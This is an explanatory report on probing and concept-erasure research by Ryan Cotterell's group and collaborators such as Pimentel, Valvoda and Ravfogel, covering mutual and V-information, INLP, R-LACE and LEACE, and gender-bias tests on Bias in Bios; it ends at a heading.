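# Ryan Cotterell's students and collaborators and the spread of their probing and concept erasure methods

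## The people and the concepts they shared

Probing and concept erasure are two methods for studying what a neural network has encoded about its input. A language model turns each word into a long vector of numbers, called a representation, and computes a new one at each layer. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning, so researchers can't tell by looking at them whether they record that a word is a verb, or that a sentence is about a woman. Probing tests for such information indirectly, by training a classifier to predict human-annotated labels for words from their representations alone, then scoring it on words held out of the training. Concept erasure changes the representations so that classifiers of a chosen kind can no longer predict a concept, such as gender, from them.

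By 2020 probing was a routine tool in natural language processing, but researchers disagreed about what a high score meant. A probe might score well because the network encoded grammar, or because the probe had learned the grammar from its training labels. Ryan Cotterell and a changing group of students and colleagues in Cambridge and Zurich responded by treating probing as a measurement of information. Cotterell also worked on erasure with Shauli Ravfogel of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, whose group had started on it earlier.

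### Who did what

Cotterell earned a doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins University under Jason Eisner. Cotterell's own biography lists later posts as a lecturer at Cambridge and an assistant professor at ETH Zurich, where the group is called Rycolab.

Tiago Pimentel and Josef Valvoda were doctoral students at Cambridge, both supervised by Cotterell and the Cambridge computational linguist Simone Teufel. Pimentel dates the doctorate from October 2019 to October 2023 and names both advisers, as does Facebook Research on its page for Pimentel's 2021 fellowship, but the university's record of the thesis lists only Teufel. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, gave probing its information-theoretic form. For the thesis, *On the Optimality of the Lexicon* (2023), Pimentel used coding theory to calculate how long words would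 be in an optimally brief language, built artificial vocabularies with no pressure towards brevity, and compared real languages with both. Real vocabularies do seem to be under pressure to keep words short, though the rules on which sounds can go together limit how short words can be. Since October 2023 Pimentel has been a postdoctoral researcher at ETH.

Valvoda came to computer science from law and did a doctorate from 2019 to 2023, which Valvoda's CV describes as work on deep learning for legal arguments. Valvoda then held a postdoctoral post in Copenhagen and is now a researcher at Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects.

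Rowan Hall Maudslay, another co-author of the 2020 paper, was a research assistant at ETH before starting a doctorate at Cambridge. His University of Cambridge page also lists two papers with Cotterell on probes for syntax. His later work is mostly on metaphor. *ChainNet* (Maudslay, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) maps how the senses of English nouns derive from one another. Maudslay was then affiliated with Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science.

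Before any of the probing papers, Hall Maudslay wrote *It's All in the Name* (2019) with Hila Gonen, Cotterell and Teufel. The paper addresses gender bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as one fixed vector. Embeddings reflect the text they are trained on, so if "nurse" mostly appears near "she", its vector moves closer to those of female words. One existing remedy was to copy the whole corpus, swap "he" with "she" and "king" with "queen" throughout the copy, and train on both versions. Hall Maudslay and his co-authors instead swapped the gendered words in each document of the original corpus with a probability of one half, which keeps the corpus the same size. They also swapped first names, pairing each male name with a female one of similar frequency and similarly strong association with one gender.

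Earlier methods could move "nurse" away from "she" and still leave it grouped with other stereotypically female words. When the researchers clustered the words that had been most biased before treatment, swapping the names as well cut the clusters' purity, or how closely they matched gender, by 49%. This method changes the training text before there are any representations to edit, so it is more a rival to concept erasure than an early version of it. Gonen links the two approaches as a co-author of INLP, one of the first erasure methods.

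Ravfogel collaborated with Cotterell but was never Cotterell's student. In *Prestigious Fellowship Awarded to Bar-Ilan PhD Student* (2022), Bar-Ilan University described Ravfogel as a doctoral candidate in its natural language processing laboratory. At the end of 2024, Ravfogel announced that the doctorate was complete and that a faculty fellowship at New York University (NYU) would follow a research visit to Cotterell's laboratory in Zurich. Ravfogel was still at NYU in May 2026.

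Judging by the author lists on Ravfogel's publications page, Cotterell did not work on INLP or on amnesic probing, which tests how a model behaves after an erasure. His joint papers with Ravfogel begin with R-LACE in 2022 and go on to cover the theory of linear guardedness, as well as steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its representations. LEACE came out of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with Ravfogel and Cotterell as co-authors. Ravfogel presented INLP and R-LACE as a single line of work in a 2024 talk at NYU, *Identifying and Neutralizing Concepts in Neural Representations*.

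Clara Meister and Anej Svete belong to the same circle but are mainly known for other work. Meister did a doctorate at ETH from 2020 to 2024 and was a contact person for Cotterell's group. Meister's thesis, *Algorithms for Decoding Probabilistic Language Generators* (2024), is about how best to turn a language model's probabilities into text. Beam search, the standard method for tasks like translation, builds a sentence word by word and keeps only the few most probable beginnings at each step. Meister traced its success to its side effect of favouring sentences that spread their information evenly, as psycholinguists think human speakers also do. The thesis and the probing work both use information theory but have little else in common. Meister has since been a postdoctoral researcher at ETH, in a post that mainly involves designing a master's programme.

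Svete is a fourth-year doctoral fellow at the ETH AI Center, advised by Cotterell and Valentina Boeva, and is visiting the University of Washington in 2026. Svete's field is formal language theory, which here means proving which kinds of patterns a network architecture can and cannot represent. Svete has also done some work on causal probing and counterfactual text, some of it with Ravfogel, that is closer to the subject of this report.

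### Entropy, mutual information and V-information

The vocabulary that these researchers share comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Entropy measures how uncertain something is before any evidence comes in. For a tag T that takes the value t with probability p(t), the entropy in bits is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A tag with two equally likely values, say noun and verb, has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. If nine words in ten were nouns, the entropy would drop to about 0.47 bits, because guessing "noun" would usually be right.

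Conditional entropy, H(T | R), is the uncertainty left over for someone who has the representation R and makes perfect use of it. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody can compute H(T | R) for a real network, since that would take the true probability of every tag given every possible vector. What researchers have is a probe, which outputs probabilities of its own, q(t | r). The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t | r), taken at the correct tag for each word. It is large when the probe gave the correct tag a low probability. On average it can never fall below H(T | R), and it equals H(T | R) only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Putting the cross-entropy in place of the conditional entropy therefore gives a floor under the mutual information:

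I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe.

Take the noun-or-verb tag again, with its 1 bit. Suppose a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits on new words, which is what it would score by giving the correct tag a probability of 84% every time. The representation then holds at least 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 bits about the tag. A larger probe might get the cross-entropy down to 0.10 bits, and the floor would rise to 0.90 without any change in the network. This is why Pimentel and colleagues told researchers to use the best probe they could find, when the usual advice was to keep probes simple. (Strictly, the floor holds for averages over all the words the network could meet. A finite test set only gives an estimate of it, and the figure for H(T) has an error too.)

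Accuracy can be misleading here. When there is 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, a probe that is right on 80% of words and always gives its choice a probability of 80% has a cross-entropy of 0.72 bits, which puts the floor at 0.28 bits. If the probe makes the same choices but gives each a probability of 99%, its accuracy is still 80%, but its cross-entropy rises to about 1.34 bits. This is more than the initial uncertainty, so the floor is below zero and uninformative.

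Mutual information doesn't account for how hard information is to extract, which limits what it can show about how a network works. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the tag is "yes" when they match. The two numbers determine the tag, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But a linear classifier can only weight the numbers and add them, so it can't reliably tell whether they match.

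Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues dealt with this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They fix a family V of permitted predictors. V-information is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach without the representation, minus the lowest that any member can reach with it. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the two-number example has zero V-information. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear classifier can predict the tag from the product, and the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Mutual information can never rise this way, because processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

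Mutual information indicates whether a property is present at all, while V-information measures how much of it a given class of models can extract. Erasure depends on V-information, because linear guardedness, the condition that methods like LEACE aim for, means that the linear V-information is zero.

Valvoda and Pimentel also applied this arithmetic to law. *What About the Precedent* (2021), which they wrote with Niklas Stoehr, Cotterell and Teufel, addresses an old dispute among jurists about what makes an earlier case binding on a later one. Lord Halsbury thought it was the earlier judges' arguments, and Arthur Goodhart thought it was the facts of the earlier case. The researchers collected judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the cases cited in them. They trained classifiers to predict the outcome of a case, and measured how much the cross-entropy fell when the classifier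 also had the arguments, or the facts, of the cited cases. The arguments shared 0.38 nats of information with the outcome (about 0.55 bits), and the facts shared 0.18 nats (about 0.26 bits).

This favours Halsbury, at least for that court, although Goodhart's view fitted better for some articles of the human rights convention. But the figures depend on the classifiers. A difference between two cross-entropies is an estimate that could be too high or too low, and a classifier that handled legal argument better than narrative would produce the same kind of gap.

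### What they have said in public

Ravfogel has questioned whether language models can report on their own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments that seemed to show they can. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had computed labels from a model's internal activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the input embeddings, the vectors that the network receives before it processes the sentence, and these probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In a related test with three possible answers, Gemma 3 27B had identified how strongly it held one of two conflicting beliefs with 48% accuracy. A probe given only the names of two entities from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%. Success in these tests therefore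 does not require access to the model's internal states.

Lindsey's 2025 experiments at Anthropic are harder to explain away, because the researcher adds a vector directly to the model's activations and asks whether the model notices. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook these trials for tampering, which suggests they detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from the original experiments, and they conclude only that the evidence for introspection is so far insufficient.

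In 2026 Pimentel gave a talk on a related topic, "Promises and Limitations of Causality for ML Interpretability", at five universities, including Oxford and Edinburgh.

Valvoda and Cotterell have argued in print against proposals to automate judges. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) argues that a program that learns from judgments is in effect a model of judges. Judges in common law countries shape the law as well as apply it, so automating them would give programs some of the power to make law. The paper held that the language models of the time came nowhere near what this takes. Models have improved a great deal since, but the paper also argued that ethical problems would remain even if a model could do the job as well as a person. In a talk at Denmark's Pioneer Centre for AI, *When Neural Networks Meet the Law*, Valvoda complained that programs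 for predicting legal outcomes "ignore half of the law there is", and drew lessons from this for aligning AI with law. In spring 2024 Cotterell's group, Rycolab, advertised a seminar for ETH students on how far people should trust ChatGPT and whether chatbots should ever have a part in legal decisions.

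## Probing as an estimate of information

A probe with enough capacity can learn almost any labelling of words, whether or not the network encodes it. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. They then trained the probe to predict these tags from the same representations. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only do this control task by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang therefore preferred probes with high accuracy on the real tags and low accuracy on the random ones, and called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

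They tested this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the hidden layer added only a tenth of a point on grammar but more than 21 points on memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the score on random tags to 80.6% and barely reduced the score on real ones. Selectivity could also change the ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that a probe can identify the word more easily there.

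### The case for the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that "the representation encodes grammar" and "the probe learned the task" are not competing explanations of a probe's success. They saw probing as a way to estimate I(T; R), the mutual information between a linguistic property T and a representation R. The entropy H(T) minus a probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on this quantity. The bound falls short of the true value by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the probe's. A better probe reduces this shortfall, so restricting probes to simple models can only make the estimate worse.

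They also objected to the control task itself. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a grammatical problem. The ideal solver is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from training and assigns the most common tag to new words. Choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though people learn words partly by memorising them.

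*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting-based probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8% below its score on real ones. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked the probe as the most selective. Control tasks assume that a representation cannot contain random labels, but each label is determined by the word's identity, which representations do contain.

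Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. Instead of scrambling the labels, they kept the real ones and degraded the representation. A control function, c, takes a representation and returns something with less in it. In their experiments it replaced the vector for a word in its sentence with a fixed vector for that word, the same in every sentence. The gain is the information lost in the swap:

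G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

A control function cannot add information, so the true gain is never negative. They estimated it by training one probe on each kind of vector and subtracting one cross-entropy from the other.

### What a sentence already contains

A theorem in the same paper undermines the measurement. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes its vectors from the sentence with no randomness, so the vectors can't hold more information about a tag than the sentence does. The theorem also assumes that no two inputs share a vector, even when the same word appears in another sentence or at another position. Somebody with unlimited resources could then recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors can't hold less information about the tag either, and the two amounts must be equal.

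The assumption that no two sentences get the same vector is fairly mild. There are countably many sentences and the vectors lie in a continuous space, so an exact collision would be very unlikely. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision with which real computers store numbers. The proof holds for any network that never gives two inputs the same vector, not just BERT, and this includes untrained networks.

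This makes the advice to use the best probe odd, because a perfect probe's result is known before the experiment begins. Even the gain would only measure how much the rest of a sentence helps in tagging a word, which is a fact about the language, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this, and called the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" under their own definition. They urged researchers to study how easily the information can be extracted, which can differ between a sentence and its representation, but they did not define ease of extraction. They noted that counting a probe's layers would not measure this, because a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough.

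### The experiment in eleven languages

They ran the measurement anyway, on a multilingual version of BERT and eleven languages from Basque to Urdu. Besides parts of speech, the probes predicted dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. For each estimate they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and reported its cross-entropy on the test set. The main baseline was fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector.

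| Task | Initial uncertainty, H(T) | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 3.61 bits | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| English, dependency labels | 4.48 bits | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Turkish, part of speech | 3.03 bits | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Turkish, dependency labels | 3.95 bits | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

For English parts of speech, fastText leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits. Context matters more for dependency labels, where BERT reduces the uncertainty from 1.00 bits to 0.45, a gain of 0.55 bits and the largest share in any of the eleven languages. BERT beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven languages, but on parts of speech in only five.

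A true gain cannot be negative, so the Turkish figure of −0.13 bits must reflect error in the probes. Each cross-entropy is the true conditional entropy plus the probe's own error, so the estimated gain equals the true gain plus the fastText probe's error minus the BERT probe's error. For Turkish, the BERT probe's error must therefore have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to finite training data. But the amount of data can't fully explain the results, because Marathi had a gain of 0.14 with only about 3,000 training words, while Finnish had a gain of −0.06 with over 160,000. The same errors affect the positive figures, so the 0.16 bits for English could be too high or too low, and the experiment provides no way to tell which.

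### Three revisions

Six months later the group stopped using performance as its only criterion. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agreed that accuracy alone reveals nothing about a representation, but showed that simplicity alone is no better, because the simplest linear probes do best on one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. So they plotted accuracy against complexity and kept only the probes that no other probe beat on both, the Pareto frontier. They measured the complexity of linear probes by the size or rank of the weight matrix, and that of larger probes by how well they could memorise shuffled labels.

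In part-of-speech tagging for Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes did better on fastText and one-hot vectors than on BERT at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task being too easy, since a dictionary lookup already tags 86% of English words correctly. They proposed full dependency parsing instead, in which the probe reconstructs the tree of grammatical links for the whole sentence. On that task, the area under the frontier in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. In Marathi, BERT still scored slightly lower than fastText, at 0.25 compared with 0.27.

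Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, tied ease of extraction to the amount of data rather than to the probe. Shannon's theory assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a real probe has to learn them from examples. Their "Bayesian mutual information" measures how much a representation lowers the cross-entropy of a learner that has seen N labelled examples of the task. With no examples it is zero. As N grows, it approaches the V-information for that type of probe, or the full mutual information if probes of that type can match the true probabilities. In between, it can be negative, and processing can raise it. On this view, a result like the Turkish one can mean that a learner with some 38,000 words of Turkish did better with fastText, rather than that the estimate failed.

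Pimentel and Cotterell drew learning curves in four languages, from a single example to a whole treebank (a corpus annotated with syntax trees). On English parts of speech, random vectors slowly caught up with fastText, as expected if both encode only the word's identity. With very few examples of English dependency labels, BERT and its relatives did worse than no representation, because the probes overfitted to the representations' many dimensions. They also withdrew the earlier call for harder tasks, arguing that part-of-speech tagging is hard enough when examples are scarce.

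The last revision was to measure what a component of the network could itself extract. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argued that a probe should therefore have exactly the same form as the component that takes the representation as input. They chose the attention head, the component of a transformer that gives a weight to each pair of words and so lets information pass between them. Their probe was a new attention head of the same size, trained to put high weights on pairs linked in the syntax tree.

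Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence in their data carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. Their probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, or 90%, and 25.5 from RoBERTa, a retrained variant. It extracted much less from an untrained network, so training does shape the representations, even though both networks contain the same information by the 2020 theorem. But when they examined the attention weights that BERT's own heads compute, none looked much like syntax trees. They left it to other methods, such as amnesic probing, to test whether BERT uses the syntax that it could use.

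The 2022 paper measures V-information and takes the family V from the network's design. This choice is less arbitrary than a general preference for linear probes, and it differs greatly from the advice to "use the best probe". But each measurement covers only one component of the network.

### Syntax without meaning

All these measures assume that the labels capture the property of interest. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, doubted this for syntax, because in ordinary text a probe can guess that "dog" is the subject of "barked" from what the words mean. They took English test sentences and replaced many of the words with invented ones that had the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which left the syntax trees unchanged. They then trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on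 the nonsense sentences.

Every probe on these models performed worse. The perceptron probe's accuracy in recovering the links in the tree fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, although with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe predicts how far apart two words are in the tree, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 dropped just below a baseline that links each word to its neighbour.

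The probes had evidently relied on meaning as well as syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell rightly drew no conclusion about how much syntax BERT encodes. The probes' training data contained no invented words, so the unfamiliar words may account for part of the drop. Training the probes on nonsense too would be a fairer test, but it would have required more invented words than the researchers had.

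### Parallel work and uptake

Two of the main alternatives were public before the 2020 reply and do not draw on it. Xu and colleagues posted their theory of V-information in February 2020. Their leading example is decryption, which makes a message usable without adding any mutual information. This usability is close to the ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues asked for in April, and in a footnote they named Xu and colleagues' theory as a possible exception to the lack of attempts to capture it.

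In March, Voita and Titov (2020) had published another measure, description length, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the tags. She sends him a small batch of tags, both train the same probe on it, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. Description length is the total number of bits sent, which is small if the probe learns quickly and well. On the input layer of ELMo, accuracy was higher for Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), the reverse of the correct ranking. Description length ranked them correctly, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. It also gave the correct ranking with all ten probe designs, while accuracy gave the wrong one with eight.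 Pimentel and Cotterell later objected that description length keeps growing with the size of the dataset, whereas their own measure converges.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) disputed the 2020 framework's conclusions in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, using its equations to defend Hewitt and Liang. A probe's cross-entropy equals H(T) − I(T; R) plus the probe's error, so a low value can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. They also derived nearly identical errors for control tasks and control functions when both use cross-entropy, and called the two methods equivalent.

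That claim is too strong. The full derivation assumes that the controls are completely random, but Hewitt and Liang's tags and the fastText vectors both depend on the word. In tests on more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy correlate just as weakly with each other, but these weak correlations are better evidence that all of the criteria are noisy.

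Hewitt replied with new co-authors in *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). They accepted the theorem but concluded that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." They used V-information instead, and found a flaw in subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's. A representation that encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words would score below a plain word vector, so the gain would be negative, although the representation contains just what the word vector lacks. This can happen only with limited probes, because with perfect ones the gain equals the information that the representation adds to the baseline.

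Conditional probing compares a probe given both the baseline and the representation with a probe given only the baseline. On ELMo, simple subtraction had estimated 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing estimated 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss in the second layer was therefore only a loss of word identity. In RoBERTa, too, contextual information lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

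In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021), who like Cotterell were at ETH, stayed closer to the original proposal. They estimated the mutual information between BERT's vectors and whole graphs of a sentence's syntax or meaning, and found more information about syntax than about meaning. But if the 2020 theorem holds, the true values depend only on the sentences, so any score specific to BERT must come from the limits of the small network used for the estimate.

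Several recent papers use the control method that Pimentel and colleagues criticised. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random tags to check part-of-speech probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to step-by-step reasoning in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states will work when copied into another run. A probe could score well just by learning that early states work more often. The researchers ruled this out by shuffling the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls.

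*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. According to the 2020 argument, this is a mistake, because an unselective probe can also extract information that the representation really contains.

V-information has spread further, including outside probing. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses it to test datasets and cites both Xu's paper and Hewitt's conditional probing paper. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses it to measure information relative to an observer. Both rely on Xu's definition, so they are evidence that Xu's theory has spread, not the mutual-information view.

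## Erasing a concept, and its use in fairness research

Concept erasure started as a remedy for gender bias in word embeddings. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed that the bias occupies a linear subspace, meaning a few of the hundreds of directions in which word vectors can vary. They took the vectors for pairs such as "he" and "she", subtracted each pair's average from both vectors, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the results varied most. They then projected those directions out of the vectors for words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", by subtracting the part of each vector that lay along them.

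It isn't obvious why a social bias should lie in a linear subspace. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) named this assumption the linear subspace hypothesis and tested it by building a nonlinear version of the debiasing method. They used kernels, similarity functions that let a linear method work in a larger space of nonlinear features. With five kernels, the nonlinear version did no better than the original on tests of stereotyped associations, and they concluded that a linear subspace captures the bias well.

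This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions learn from the same few word pairs and could miss the same bias. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues removed up to ten of Bolukbasi's directions from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, and a linear classifier could still tell male-biased words from female-biased ones about as well as before.

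### INLP and R-LACE

INLP, which Ravfogel's group at Bar-Ilan published in 2020, finds its directions with a classifier instead of word pairs. It repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and call its weights θ.
2. Project θ out of every representation, replacing x with x − θ(θᵀx)/(θᵀθ).

The loop ends when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

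INLP can remove more than it needs to. Suppose a concept z and some unrelated noise n are each +1 or −1, and the representation is the pair (z + n, n). A classifier can recover z exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so INLP projects out the direction (1, −1). This leaves the sum of the two numbers, z + 2n, which still correlates with z. INLP therefore runs again and removes the only direction left. Deleting the first number alone would have been enough, since n is unrelated to z.

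The best direction for predicting a concept, in other words, is not always the best one to remove. R-LACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for the second kind of direction. It sets up a contest between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

The predictor adjusts θ to lower the loss, and the projection adjusts P to raise it. For least-squares regression they solved the contest exactly. The direction to remove is the covariance between the representation and the concept, which in the example above is (1, 0), the first number. They found no such formula for classification. Projections of a fixed rank do not form a convex set, which makes the search hard, so they let P range over weighted averages of projections as well and took alternating gradient steps. (This relaxation is the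 R in the name.)

Removing a single direction from GloVe embeddings with R-LACE cut a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender from 100% to almost 50%. INLP had not reduced accuracy to chance after removing 20 directions.

The standard test for fairness uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short web biographies that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. Each biography is labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. Researchers encode the biographies with BERT, erase gender from the vectors, and see how well a classifier can still predict the profession. To measure bias, they compare the classifier's true positive rates for women and men in each profession, such as the shares of female and male surgeons it correctly labels as surgeons. The gap in the table below is the root mean square of these differences over all professions.

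| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy, so removing one direction with R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as removing 100 with INLP, and it reduced profession accuracy far less. But the gap fell by only a quarter. With BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. Ravfogel and colleagues conceded that the link between hiding gender and closing the gap was unclear.

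They also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of face photographs. It drew something like sunglasses on every face so that a linear classifier could not tell who wore glasses. Erasing a concept makes examples alike in that respect, which can mean adding a feature to all of them rather than removing it.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the minimax game with a formula. The formula rests on the theorem that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector.

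In one half of the proof, a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a class can't be lower than the loss at that average output. If all the class means coincide, the average output is the same for every class, so the predictor can do no better than a constant. In the other half, if the means differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to a constant predictor lowers its cross-entropy, so the representation is not guarded.

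Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the class labels. LEACE achieves this with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]),

where E[X] is the overall mean, W is a whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P is a projection. The formula works in three steps:

1. Whiten: centre the vectors and rescale them so that they vary equally in all directions, with no correlations between coordinates.
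2. Project: pick out the part of each whitened vector that lies in the directions correlated with the concept.
3. Unwhiten: convert that part back to the original scale, and subtract it from x.

In the earlier example, LEACE turns (z + n, n) into (n, n). It can remove z from the first number and leave the noise because the second number equals that noise. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for deleting the first number and 3 for INLP, which deletes both. INLP and R-LACE use only orthogonal projections, which cannot produce (n, n). Belrose and colleagues proved that no affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) can achieve linear guardedness with a smaller average squared change than LEACE.

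The theorem in the LEACE paper also implies that three methods from other groups, SAL, Mean Projection and Fair PCA, reach linear guardedness with suitable settings. LEACE changes the representations less than they do. It was also about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

On Bias in Bios, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% after LEACE, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. When Belrose and colleagues then retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

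A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the mean vectors for men and women over all biographies, while the gap compares men and women within the same profession. Differences within professions can survive the erasure, and a retrained classifier can use them. This matters because anyone who receives erased vectors will probably train a new classifier on them.

### What linear guardedness lets through

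The papers on INLP and amnesic probing assumed that a linear classifier could not recover an erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) found a flaw in this assumption. Ravfogel and Goldberg had also co-written both earlier papers.

Their counterexample uses the two numbers from the V-information example, each +1 or −1 at random. Class A contains the points where they match, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so the points are linearly guarded. But a classifier with four outputs can be trained to predict the quadrant, which reveals the class. Its weights are α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), so at the point (1, 1) the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum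 of the exponentials. With α = 3, the correct quadrant gets a probability of 99.5%.

The four scores are linear in the representation, and another linear model cannot recover the class from them. Picking the largest score is the nonlinear step that makes the class recoverable. Most classifiers take this step, including one that chooses among 28 professions.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved a theorem about classifiers with two outputs. It concerns simplified linear models that give only two probabilities, one for the answer they predict and one for the other. If such models can extract less than ε of information about a two-valued concept from the representations, they can also extract less than ε from a two-way classifier's predictions. Chaining two of these models gives another model of the same kind, so a model applied to the predictions can't extract more information than such models can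 extract directly from the representations.

However, a linear classifier can answer "yes" at (1, 1) and "no" at the other three points, so that a "yes" always means class A. The theorem doesn't cover this case because one of the simplified models can get the class right at three of the four points, which violates the theorem's condition. LEACE guarantees only that the class means are equal, which isn't enough for the theorem to apply.

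They tested both cases on Bias in Bios, using R-LACE to erase gender. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked little about gender. The researchers then trained softmax classifiers with 2 to 64 outputs specifically to pass on gender, and 4 to 8 outputs were enough to recover it almost completely. Because those outputs were arbitrary labels rather than professions, the experiment shows that a leak is possible, but not that an ordinary profession classifier would cause one.

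### When the task and the attribute go together

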